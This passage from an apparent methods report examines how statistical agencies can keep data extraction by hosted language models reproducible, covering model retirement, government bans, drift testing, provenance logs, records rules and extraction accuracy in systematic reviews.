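A program that calls a hosted model names the model in each request. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point at a different model while the agency's code stays the same. Google Cloud offers aliases that switch automatically to the newest stable version of a Gemini model. OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` points to the current ChatGPT model, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. An agency that used this alias to code answers to a monthly survey from July to December would have relied on at least four versions of the model. OpenAI recommends other names for production work.

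The usual protection is a pinned version, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, which the provider does not swap for a newer release. A model's name doesn't always show whether it is pinned. Anthropic's `claude-opus-4-5`, for instance, has no date but refers to one fixed release, and will stop working when Anthropic retires that release. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked what would happen to the alias `gpt-5-mini` once OpenAI shut down the dated version, and whether it was safe to migrate to the alias. Using the alias might keep a chatbot running, but it would be a poor choice for a statistical series because the alias could later point to a different model.

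### Changes behind the same name

Pinning is meant to fix the model's weights, but the provider also controls the system around them. Schmalbach's *How Model Updates Break LLM Reproducibility* lists several parts that can change, including safety filters, hidden instructions the provider adds to each request, and the hardware. Suppose an agency uses a hosted model to code causes of death, and the provider tightens its filter on self-harm. The model might then refuse to code some suicides, and the published number of suicides would drop even though the weights were the same.

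Schmalbach also cites DriftBench, a 2026 study that compared 236,985 prompt-response pairs across different chips, serving programs and levels of numerical precision. In one production case, an upgrade reversed 23.85% of the labels that marked text as safe or unsafe. Drift in that upgrade was unusually high, so agencies should not expect a typical upgrade to reverse as many.

Some changes are easy to notice. For example, Anthropic removed the temperature setting, so a program that still sends a temperature value can get an error.

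The best-known evidence that hosted models change is now mainly of historical interest. As Schmalbach recounts, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion questions in March and 22.1% in June, partly because it refused more of them. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, but a program can fail that test just because the model put an explanation around it. Because the study compared two releases, it shows the danger of following an alias but does not show that a pinned version changes.

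### How long a pinned version lasts

Providers eventually retire pinned model versions, after which every request to them fails. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and the notice for recent retirements has been close to that minimum.

| Claude version | Date in its name | Retirement date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
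| Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 62 days |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

The 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised longer notice than the company gives now, at least six months for all but its little-used first models. The last three versions in the table are available for 13 to 15 months, so an agency could use each for one round of an annual survey, or two at most. Anthropic's dates apply only to the platforms it operates. Amazon Bedrock and one of the two Google services that offer Claude set their own dates, so an agency that buys through them has to check a different list.

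The notice OpenAI gives before shutting down a model depends on the type of model. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a guide for developers, says this can be as little as two weeks for preview models and is at least three months for specialised variants, though safety or legal concerns can shorten these periods. Users of older image models got six months, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. OpenAI says some customers may be able to negotiate dedicated capacity with its sales team to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

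Providers retire models because of the cost of running them. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, but says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. It hopes to make old models available again at some point. Until then, an inspector can't re-run a 2025 Claude Opus 4 extraction through Anthropic, even though the weights still exist.

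### Re-running published studies

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tested whether research that depends on commercial language models can be reproduced. They examined 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences, 69 of which used OpenAI models. Only 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and only five of those 18 could be run.

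The team ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, on a budget of $500 each. They used the results to estimate a range that should contain 95% of repeat runs, and counted a published figure as reproduced if it fell within that range.

| Task in the original study | Published figures inside the range |
|---|---|
| Translating programs into other languages | None of 2 |
| Summarising code | None |
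| Writing search patterns from plain-language requests | 5 of 26 |
| Finding security flaws in code | About two thirds |
| Sorting computer logs into a standard form | 25 of 32 |

None of the five studies was fully reproducible. Angermeir and colleagues classed the last two as partly reproduced and the other three as not reproduced. The largest gap was in program translation, where the original paper reported that 79.9% of translations from Python were correct and the new runs produced 45.6% to 55.3%. The code summary study had proposed a new way of writing prompts that was meant to beat a simpler one, but in the new runs it did slightly better than the simpler one for one programming language and worse for the other two. Results also varied widely within the partly reproduced security study, where one measure ranged from 50% to 82% across the 30 runs.

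Most of the failures had nothing to do with language models. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to recover. Among the 18 that looked usable, six had missing files, six had problems with the versions of their software libraries, five had ordinary bugs, and five were affected by retired models. A study could have more than one of these problems. Angermeir and colleagues identify retirement as the only cause specific to commercial models, and they had no way to fix it.

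It is harder to say why three of the studies that ran gave different results. The translation paper didn't specify which version of GPT-4 it had used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. The difference in results could come from that choice, a change in OpenAI's service or differences in the setup. OpenAI has promised not to change a pinned model in ways that affect its output, but too few of the studies had named a pinned version for the team to test this.

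These were academic papers about programming, and the team chose not to ask the original researchers for help. An agency that stores its own code and records the exact version should avoid most of the problems the team found, but it would still be affected when a model is retired.

### Orders to stop using a model

A model's retirement date is announced in advance, but a government can cut off access with almost no warning. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to PBS, most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon had six months.

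Nextgov/FCW's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reports that the State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model whose training data ended 13 months before Claude's. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* covers other agencies. About 100 Treasury engineers switched to other coding assistants, which a spokesman said was easy. The Department of Health and Human Services turned off access to Claude for all staff while it waited for guidance. NASA had one chatbot in a pilot and another planned, both listed as using Claude Sonnet 3.5, and it was unclear whether either had a substitute ready. Anthropic had already retired that model from its own service in October 2025, so NASA may have had to switch anyway.

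Nearly all the publicly known uses were chatbots, coding assistants and drafting aids. The closest to a data pipeline was the International Trade Administration's plan to automate analytical reports, and that agency stopped using Claude. The episode shows how quickly an agency can lose a model, but there is no public example of how such a loss affects a statistical series. A State Department source told FedScoop that the ban had vindicated the department's decision to build its chatbot on several models. A second model would also keep a data pipeline running, but it would make different errors from the first.

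The courts later ruled differently on the ban for civilian agencies and the Pentagon. On 26 March, about four weeks after the order, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked it, but several agencies had already switched. In August she ruled that the government's actions were "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026)). Her August ruling barred the agencies named in the lawsuit from enforcing the order, according to AFP's *US court rules Pentagon ban of Anthropic unlawful*. On 25 September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's separate decision to exclude Claude from its systems. Lin's ruling remained in effect (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)), and Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic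 Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Civilian agencies covered by Lin's ruling can use Claude again, but the ruling doesn't undo the changes they made in March.

The second interruption affected Anthropic's customers everywhere. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it shut off both models for everyone. Lawfare described the ban as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*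 (2026). By 1 July Fable 5 was widely available again, but Mythos 5 was open only to government-approved US organisations.

Few agencies could have built much on models that were only days old. The order did not cover older versions of Claude, so an agency that had pinned one could have kept using it. An agency that had moved to Fable 5 immediately would have had to wait nearly three weeks or use another model, which is a good reason not to put a new release straight into production.

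### Keeping a copy of the weights

An agency that stores an open-weight model, as the Census Bureau does, can use the same weights for as long as it wants, because no supplier can retire its copy. *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, a 2026 preprint that Schmalbach cites, reports that with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, models the researchers ran themselves repeated their own output 95.6% of the time, compared with 22.1% for hosted models.

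In return, the agency has to pay for suitable computers and for staff to run them. It also has to keep the software used with the weights, including the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the serving program, because changing any of it can change the results. If the hardware fails after the manufacturer has stopped making it, the newer chip that replaces it may round numbers differently.

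A stored model also goes out of date. Its training data won't include jobs that appeared later, and a classifier has to be retrained whenever the code list changes. An agency that stores the weights can therefore choose when to change its model, but will still have to change it eventually. A stored copy wouldn't help if the government ordered the agency itself to stop using that model.

### Testing on a schedule

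An agency that stays with a hosted model can regularly test it on a fixed set of records, as ONS planned to do with Survey Assist, and compare the answers with experts' codes. The test is most sensitive if the agency compares each record's result with its earlier result. If, out of n records, the model now gets b wrong that it used to get right, and c right that it used to get wrong, its accuracy has fallen by (b − c) / n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c) / n.

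For example, accuracy on a test set of 1,000 records might drop from 94% to 92% because 30 records went from right to wrong (b = 30) and 10 went from wrong to right (c = 10). The standard error of this 2-point drop is about 0.6 points, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. If the agency had used a different random sample of 1,000 records each time, the standard error would have been about 1.1 points, and the same drop could easily have been chance.

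The agency should also look at b and c separately. If both are 100, accuracy hasn't changed, but at least 200 records are coded differently, and the totals for individual codes may have changed. The agency can tell whether 200 is unusual only if it knows how many records differ between ordinary runs.

Experts have to code the test records only once, and repeating the test costs little more than the model calls. But an agency that tests monthly may produce up to a month of affected data before it discovers a problem. The agency also can't identify the cause from the test, because it can't see whether the provider changed the weights, a filter or the hardware. Over the years, the test records will become less typical of what people write, so the agency has to add new ones while keeping enough old ones for comparison.

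### Linking the old series to the new

When an agency must change models, it can have the old and new models code the same records for a time and use the overlap to join the two series. It multiplies earlier figures for each code by N / O, where O is the number of records the old model assigns to that code and N is the number the new model assigns. Suppose the old model codes 1,000 of this year's answers as office clerks and the new one codes 1,100. The factor is 1.1, so last year's figure of 950 becomes 1,045, which is comparable with this year's 1,100. Without this adjustment, readers could mistake the change of model for a change in the workforce.

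With 60 days' notice, a monthly survey would have about two months of overlap, and an annual survey might have none. The agency can still compare the two models after the old one is shut down, because it already has the old model's codes for past years. If it has kept the original answers, it can run them through the new model at any time. At six hours per run, the Census Bureau's coder could recode a whole year in about three days, if each run covers one month of cases. The agency can't do this if privacy rules require it to delete what people wrote.

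Using a single factor is correct only if the two models would have differed in the same way in earlier years, which may not be true if the wording of answers has changed. Recoding a sample from several years would show whether the factor is stable. For rare codes, the factor will be unreliable because two or three records can change it a lot. Applying the factor only makes the old figures consistent with the new model. Experts would have to code some of the records on which the models disagree to find out which model is more accurate, and this is likely to cost more than running both models.

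Agencies that rely on clerks have the same problem, as the Census Bureau found with its 2024 figures for office workers.

### How scripts decay

Defenders of language models can fairly say that scripts don't stay the same for years either. A script depends on software libraries, which other people update, and on the format of its sources. If the agency that reported the £2.4 million award to Calder Council starts writing "GBP 2.4m", a script that searches for a pound sign will miss the amount.

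The study by Angermeir and colleagues gives some evidence of how quickly code decays. Conference reviewers had certified the materials for 16 of the papers as reusable, but about a year later half of the 16 did not meet that standard. Most had not been edited since, so either the reviewers had been too generous or the surrounding software had changed. Problems with library versions were as common as missing files.

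Library problems can often be repaired, though. In the code summary study, the team got outdated functions working again by installing old versions of the libraries. But most of the study had also used an OpenAI model that no longer existed, and the team could not fix that part. Old libraries usually remain available as files, so an agency can store them with the script in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. A customer can't store a hosted model but can store an open-weight one, which decays in much the same way as a script.

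A script's decay can also be easier to spot than a model's. A missing library or renamed function usually stops the program with an error, whereas a changed model keeps returning values that fit the schema. A new source format is more dangerous for a script, which may keep running but return blanks or read the wrong column. A language model would probably still read "GBP 2.4m" correctly, even if no one noticed that the format had changed.

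Fixed code can last a long time if it is maintained. The Census Bureau's older coder stayed in use for about 13 years. An agency using pinned versions of Claude, each lasting 13 to 15 months, would have had to change models about ten times in that period.

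## Can a record of the run take the place of re-running it?

Once a provider retires a model, nobody can re-run the extractions that relied on it. The agency may still have a record of what the model read and returned, and Webb's argument for process evidence implies that a good record is enough. Some official rules on reproducibility call for producing the same result again, while others call only for a method that an outsider can follow.

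### Same result or traceable method

The main US rules on the quality of government information are the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002). They set a reproducibility standard for "influential" information, which has a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. Such information must be "capable of being substantially reproduced, subject to an acceptable degree of imprecision". Someone who analyses the same data with the same methods should get similar results, though not necessarily identical ones. The more the information matters, the less imprecision the guidelines allow.

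The budget office also didn't require anyone to repeat an analysis, as long as the agency was open enough about its data, assumptions and methods that an outsider could. John Graham, the official who signed the guidelines, put it more simply at a workshop described in the National Research Council's *Ensuring the Quality of Data Disseminated by the Federal Government* (2003): "Show me what numbers or assumptions you have used", and how they add up to the published number. The office valued openness as a way to find errors, but thought it more important that outsiders could see how much a result depended on the agency's choices.

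The guidelines are more lenient about original data than about analysis. Agencies can decide, after consulting experts, which kinds of data should meet the standard. It is unclear whether LLM extraction counts as original data or analysis. A statistical office could reasonably treat an occupation code assigned by a model as data, as it would one assigned by a clerk. A label such as "munchable", which the Veterans Affairs program gave to contracts it classified as dispensable, is closer to a conclusion.

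If privacy or trade secrets prevent an agency from publishing its data and methods, it must carry out especially rigorous robustness checks, such as testing whether another method changes the figure. It must still disclose its data sources, quantitative methods and assumptions. An agency that relies on a company's secret model could run a second model and publish how the results differ. The guidelines may change. A bill that would require the budget office to update them within a year passed the House in February 2026 and went to the Senate, according to Legisletter's *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*.

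More recent US policy puts more weight on publishing code. In a later memo, the budget office asked agencies to release the computer code behind their analyses where law and policy allow, according to E&E News. The White House's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025) directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, including source code, as far as practicable. The requirement covers only what the agency possesses, so an agency that uses a hosted model could publish its prompts and its own code but not the model's weights. The order also directs agencies to document how uncertainty carries through their models. For LLM extraction, that would include how wrongly extracted values affect the final figures.

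The guidance that followed the order comes closer to requiring an identical result. The White House science office (OSTP, 2025) defines replicability as repeating a study with the same methods and conditions "to achieve the same result". It uses "reproducibility" for reaching consistent results through several different methods. The UK government's *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* uses "reproducibility" for recreating the original results from the same data, code and procedures. Similar totals from two different models would be evidence of reproducibility under the US definition but not the UK one.

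In the UK, producers of official statistics follow the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025). The Department for Work and Pensions' *Statement of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* lists the Code's ten areas of practice, which include being transparent, rigorous and open about quality. An office could do all of these with a traceable method whose output varies slightly between runs. At least one department, the science and technology department (DSIT), already uses language models under the Code to capture publicly available data, which it then validates and checks for consistency.

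The Office for National Statistics (ONS) sets a stricter standard for its own analysts. Under its *ONS minimum RAP*, analysis is reproducible if analysts can "always produce the same outputs again given the same data". Read literally, this rules out LLM extraction whose output varies at all between runs, unless the office stores the model's answers and treats them as part of the data.

### What an agency may delete

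An agency can rely on stored answers only if it keeps them, and US records law does not always require it to. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains that using an AI system does not by itself create a federal record. A prompt probably becomes one if the agency saves it in its own system and staff share it or use it for official work. Saved outputs that the agency uses in its business also count, as do models and code that it develops itself, but commercial products such as ChatGPT do not.

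The National Archives memo lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, meaning one used to create a later record, once the later record exists. A raw model response seems to fit this description, since its purpose is to fill a row in a database. But the underlying rule, as it appears in the Department of Energy's *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022), excludes anything the agency needs as evidence of decision-making, and allows destruction only when the agency no longer needs the record for its business.

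So an agency might be entitled to delete every raw response the day after it loads the values, unless it has decided that the responses are evidence. In a similar example from the National Archives memo, an agency may decide that staff who answer freedom of information requests must save the prompts they used to search for documents, because it may later have to describe the search in a formal declaration. An agency that plans to defend its data with a log would have to decide that the responses are evidence before the first run.

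### A record for one amount

Suppose a model reads the report on Calder Council and, for the second payment, returns the running total of £3 million instead of the payment itself, £600,000. A reviewer then corrects the amount. A full provenance record for that amount might look like this.

| Field | Invented example | What an inspector can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of source file | `7be1c0…` | Whether a file is the one the model read |
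| Page and passage | Page 12, "which took the total to £3 million" | Where the model's value came from |
| Model version | `example-model-2025-11-03` | Which model returned it |
| Prompt | Version 7, with full text | What instruction the model received |
| Schema | Version 3, amount as a whole number | Which answers were possible |
| Settings | Temperature 0, no seed | How much deliberate randomness there was |
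| Raw response | `{"amount_gbp": 3000000}` | What the model returned before other code handled it |
| Parsing code | Version `a41e09` | How a program turned the response into a stored value |
| Validation result | Passage found in file, amount within budget | Which automatic checks the value passed |
| Reviewer | Analyst 12, changed 3000000 to 600000 | Who accepted the value and what they changed |
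| Time | 3 February 2026, 10:42 | Which rules and versions applied |

In this example, both automatic checks passed although the amount was wrong. If the record left out the raw response and the reviewer's change, an inspector would see a correct £600,000 next to a passage about £3 million and might suspect the wrong person of a mistake. The reviewer should also add the passage that supports the correction, "It paid a further £600,000".

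The record for a scripted pipeline could be much shorter, because an inspector who has the source file, the script and the right versions of its libraries can work out the rest by running the program. A clerk's record would contain the coding manual instead of the prompt, and the only raw response would be the code the clerk typed.

Agencies don't have to invent a format for these records. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published one called PROV. It has three basic categories: entities, such as files and values; activities, such as an extraction or a review; and agents, the people, organisations or software with some responsibility for what happened. In a simplified version of PROV's notation, part of the Calder Council record would be:

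```
used(extraction, report)
used(extraction, prompt_v7)
wasGeneratedBy(response, extraction)
wasAssociatedWith(extraction, model)
wasDerivedFrom(final_amount, response)
wasAttributedTo(final_amount, analyst_12)
```

A program can follow these links backwards from the final amount to the response, then to the extraction and the report. The settings and the time become attributes of the extraction. PROV has no standard names for attributes such as temperature or schema version, so two agencies could follow it and still record different details.

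The agency also has to decide how to record the model. The fourth line lists it as an agent, which PROV allows for software. The agency could instead list the model as an entity that the extraction used, like the prompt, and name the official who ran the extraction as the agent. This seems better for public data, because an official can answer for a mistake.

### Using stored answers again

A pipeline can store model responses in a cache and reuse them. Before each model call, the program computes a key such as k = H(prompt, model, input, schema), where H is a hash function. If the cache has an answer under that key, the program uses it. Otherwise, the program calls the model and stores the result. Changing one character of the prompt changes the key, so the program can't use an answer to the old prompt by mistake.

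Reuse also benefits the people whose records the agency codes. If the input is only a job description, two people who write exactly the same words get the same code, however busy the server is.

Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, relied on a cache because their model service did not let them set the seed or temperature. Their system reads the code and written reports from many analyses of one dataset and maps the analysts' choices, such as how to handle missing values. They tried it on 204 analyses by AI and 19 by human teams, all addressing the question about football referees and red cards that Cui and Alexander mention. The system uses a fixed set of sixteen prompts. In several stages, the system saves the model's verdicts to a file, and ordinary scripts then apply them without calling the model.

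When Balaji and colleagues re-ran an unchanged stage, the output was byte-identical, but their audit found two ways results could still change. First, a model's name could be an alias rather than a pinned version. Second, the program got a little of its information about the analyses from a folder outside the project, and it could fail without warning if that folder was missing. The team now records the exact model version used for each call and treats the missing information as an error. Only the first problem is specific to language models, and a script could easily have the second.

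The team also measured how much the results vary without the cache of stored answers. They ran the step that groups choices into "forks", their term for questions that analysts answered in different ways, five times on each of two fixed inputs. The number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317. Replaying the stored answers always gives 317, the number in the published map, but Balaji and colleagues describe that number as one draw from the range.

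Most of the variation came from rare forks. In a comparison of two complete builds, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses reached in one build also appeared in the other. An agency could replay the stored answers to reproduce its published table exactly, and pay for a few fresh runs to show how much the table might have differed. In this project, each fresh run of the grouping step cost about $36, and the whole map cost $804.

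A replay tests the code that runs after the model. If it produces the same table, the published figures follow from the stored responses, but this does not show that the responses are right. The Department of the Interior (2026) tells its staff that people still have to check a language model's output, however consistent it is.

### What two toolkits record

*DELM* (Fithian and Skobelev, 2025) describes a free toolkit from the University of Chicago that builds much of this into LLM extraction. Each run has a configuration file that lists the data sources, the filters, the prompt, the model and its settings, and how the user will measure accuracy. The toolkit also saves the schema, the raw responses, the result of each validation check and the cost. Its cache key covers the complete prompt, the schema, the model name and the settings.

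DELM can save money by using a keyword filter, which sends the model only paragraphs that contain certain words. If the filter kept only paragraphs containing "award", and the paragraph about Calder Council's second payment lacked that word, the paragraph would not appear in a log of model calls. An inspector who has the configuration file and the source can work out what the filter removed.

Fithian and Skobelev write that identical configurations are guaranteed to give identical results, but this holds only while the stored answers survive. Users who specify a model by an alias also face the problem that Balaji and colleagues found. If the provider switches the model behind the alias halfway through a job, the cache supplies the old model's answers for documents already done and the new model processes the rest, but the log would show the same name for both.

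DELM's log mainly records the model's work. *TRACE* (2026) describes TRACE-OS, a prototype for research teams that records more of what people do. For each piece of work, it logs what the researcher asked an AI agent to do, what the agent chose, what somebody checked and who accepted the result. Work stays marked as unaccepted until someone accepts it. If the team later finds an error, it can find the affected work and see whether someone corrected the instruction as well as the output. This would help an agency that had fixed Calder Council's amount by hand but left the prompt unchanged, since the same mistake would return with the next report. *TRACE* does not claim that keeping these records improves the research.

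### Questions that a log leaves open

A good log makes some corrections much easier. Suppose an agency discovers that its model reads "£600k" as £600. It can search the stored passages for amounts that end in "k", correct those values and recalculate its totals without calling the model again. It can do this even if the provider has retired the model.

The log doesn't explain why the model made the mistake. The agency could ask the model for a reason with each value and store that too, but the reason is also model output, and nothing ensures that it matches the calculation that produced the value. The stored reason for a value of £3 million might be that the passage gives a total, when in fact two digits were almost equally probable and a rounding difference determined which one the model produced. In the tests on medical device documents, the evidence that models cited often changed between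 runs while the label stayed the same, so a citation from one run is weak evidence of why the model chose the label.

Written accounts are also incomplete when the analysis was done in code. Balaji and colleagues found that their system could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and about 53% of those in the human analyses from the written reports alone. When it compared the code with the report directly, 7% to 9% of the decisions in the code were missing from the report. That range is uncertain, because it roughly doubled when the team used a different model for the comparison. People's reports were no more complete than the AI's, so an agency shouldn't assume that a clerk's or programmer's notes describe everything they did.

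A log also covers only the text that the model read. A person can change one value by hand if the agency that paid Calder Council corrects the £600,000 to £660,000. But if the agency reissues 10,000 documents with corrections throughout, the file hashes change, the cache has no answers for the new text, and somebody needs a working model, whereas anyone with a script could run it on the new files.

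Changing a definition causes the same difficulty. An outsider might ask how much total spending would fall if the prompt had told the model to leave out emergency grants. The budget office wanted outsiders to be able to explore such questions, but they can't do so by replaying old answers. They would need to run both the altered prompt and the original on a model that is still available, to separate the effect of the new definition from the effect of the new model. Both runs require the original prompt and source files, which is a good reason to keep the full text and not just the hashes.

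Outsiders may also have reason to distrust the log, since the agency that made the mistake usually keeps it. One protection is to link the entries with a hash function H. If eᵢ is the text of entry i, the program computes hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ), so each hash depends on that entry and all the earlier ones. From time to time, the agency gives the latest hash to an outside body. If someone later alters an entry covered by that hash, the recomputed hash will no longer match the outside copy. This doesn't show whether the entry was true when the program wrote it.

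### Recording the decisions

Logs of model calls can be very large and still omit the most important choices. In Cui and Alexander's experiment, results differed because some scripts broke ties differently or kept records that listed no organisation. A log would contain those scripts, but it wouldn't state that there was a choice or explain why one option was better.

Journals ask scientists whether they used AI but not how it influenced their decisions, even though AI now helps some of them choose their research topics. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work so that others can check those decisions. Someone who reconstructs a decision months later may give a neater reason than the real one.

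Some evidence suggests that papers lack this information. The UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* reports on 547 environmental science papers from 2024 to 2026 that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or which suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised. The network promotes its own protocol for recording such decisions, so it has an interest in the finding.

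*Disclosure is not documentation* suggests a more detailed record of AI use, including the task, the model, the type of input, the prompt or its general category, what happened to the output, how a person verified it and how the researchers protected privacy. It says a brief disclosure is often enough for spelling or grammar correction. The International Science Council (2026) has proposed a similar threshold, under which researchers would disclose AI use that substantively shapes or replaces human judgement. Extracting values for a published table would normally meet that threshold.

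For an extraction pipeline, a decision record could be a page or two long. It might explain why the agency counts a running total as a mistake rather than an award, which models it tried, who chose the confidence cut-off and what error rate they were willing to accept. The developers of the Census Bureau's first coder made this kind of decision when they gave up coverage to reduce disagreement with clerks, and they published their reasons.

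### Cost, privacy and volume

Keeping fuller records takes work. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* argues that even modest use of a model on a writing project can produce dozens of conversations and hundreds of prompts. A researcher would have to find them all, remove private material, anonymise the rest for reviewers and arrange it in a readable file. The article predicts that some otherwise honest researchers would avoid this work by not declaring their AI use.

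This objection is weaker for a pipeline that sends the same few prompts thousands of times, because the program writes the log and staff don't have to search for anything. Storage is also cheap. If each record takes five kilobytes and the prompt text is stored only once, 2.1 million survey cases need about 10.5 gigabytes. The objection is stronger for the staff who designed the pipeline with a chatbot, because their conversations may be scattered over several accounts. For them, a short record of their decisions would be more useful than a complete transcript.

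Privacy is a harder problem for agencies than for most authors. The passage that supports a value may be a patient's note or a respondent's description of their job, and the raw response may repeat it. Replacing the text with a hash doesn't fully protect it, because anyone can hash a list of common job titles and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but an inspector who has only the hash still can't check the value against its passage.

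The budget office's guidelines suggest a compromise for confidential data, in which a qualified outsider repeats the analysis under the same confidentiality rules as the agency's own staff. An inspector could read the full log under those rules, and the public could see the prompts, the code, the decision record and the measured error rates.

Even with full access, an inspector can't read 2 million records. A random sample is more practical, provided the inspector, not the agency, chooses the cases. ForkSCOPE's audits deal with the same risk of a flattering selection by listing the worst cases first. The inspector should also read some source documents in full, since the log has no entries for values the model missed.

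## How accurate is extraction for systematic reviews?

Systematic reviews make it convenient to measure how often a model misses values or gets them wrong, because review teams already have people extract and verify the data. Testers can compare the model's output with the teams' finished tables.

### What reviewers extract and how testers score it

For each trial, reviewers record who took part, which treatment each group received and what the results were. Researchers have tested several models on the same ten psoriasis trials, using a list of 16 data elements that includes the participants' mean age, the percentage who were women, the dose of each drug, the number of people analysed and the effect on the main outcome. Gartlehner (2024), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, points out that the work ranges from copying and pasting to calculating.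 For example, a reviewer can copy a mean age from a table but may have to subtract the dropouts to work out the number of people analysed.

*Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* (Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues, 2025) defines five possible outcomes for each field. The table applies this scheme to 100 invented fields, 80 of which have a value in the papers.

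| What the model did | Fields |
|---|---|
| Gave the right value | 64 |
| Gave a wrong value | 6 |
| Left out a value that the paper reports | 10 |
| Gave a value that the paper does not report | 2 |
| Correctly left the field blank | 18 |

Sensitivity is the share of the 80 reported values that the model got right, 64 / (64 + 6 + 10) = 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of the 72 values it returned that were right, 64 / (64 + 6 + 2) = 89%. Specificity is the share of the 20 unreported values that it left blank, 18 / 20 = 90%. Accuracy is the share of all 100 values that it handled correctly, including correct blanks, (64 + 18) / 100 = 82%.

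Other studies score extraction differently. Some report omissions separately from accuracy, and some accept correct but vague answers, so two tools with the same advertised accuracy may perform quite differently.

### How often people get it wrong

Gartlehner cites a 2017 review in which Mathes and colleagues found at least one extraction error in up to 63% of the studies in systematic reviews. A modest error rate per value can produce such a figure. If a reviewer extracts 20 values from a study and has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

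Even carefully prepared human answers contain mistakes. For the psoriasis trials, Gartlehner's team compared the output of Claude 2 with an "enhanced" human extraction meant to serve as the reference standard. The comparison revealed 21 minor errors among the 160 human answers, including a standard deviation of 11.1 recorded as 1.1.

Claude 2 extracted 96.3% of the 160 elements correctly. It missed four values, made one rounding error and one major error, in which it gave the wrong dose and invented data for a treatment group. When the team ran the same prompts on the same papers four weeks later, the error rate was about the same (3.1%, compared with 3.7%). All except one of the errors were in different places, so the first run's errors were almost no help in finding the second's.

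Bobrovitz and colleagues (2025) tested otto-SR, a system that uses language models for every stage of a review. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, they report that it extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the usual two-person process. They developed the system themselves, so independent tests would be useful.

### A test inside six live reviews

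Most tests use finished reviews, without a human checking the model's output. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) instead tested extraction drafted by a model and checked by a person in six ongoing systematic reviews. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US federal agency, and RTI International, the research institute where Gartlehner works, funded the study.

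Each review team first defined the data it needed. One group then used the traditional method, in which one person extracts the data and another checks them. A separate group wrote prompts for Claude to extract the data, and a person checked the result. Adjudicators compared the two sets of answers without knowing which group had produced which. One adjudicator judged whether the answers agreed in substance, consulted the original article, and decided which answers were wrong and how serious the errors were. A second reviewed every disagreement, and a third settled any dispute between the first two.

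The reviews supplied 9,341 data elements from 63 studies. The two groups agreed on 77.2% of them.

| | Claude draft, checked by a person | Human-only extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

In both groups, the most common error was a missing value. The table shows that 9.0% of the elements were wrong in the group that used Claude, but fewer than 1% of the values that group returned were wrong, so almost all of its errors must have been omissions. The people checking Claude's drafts missed these omissions even though they were responsible for making sure the drafts were complete.

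A major error was one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if left uncorrected. The reviews needed about 148 elements per study, so a rate of 2.5% means nearly four major errors per study, compared with four at the human-only rate.

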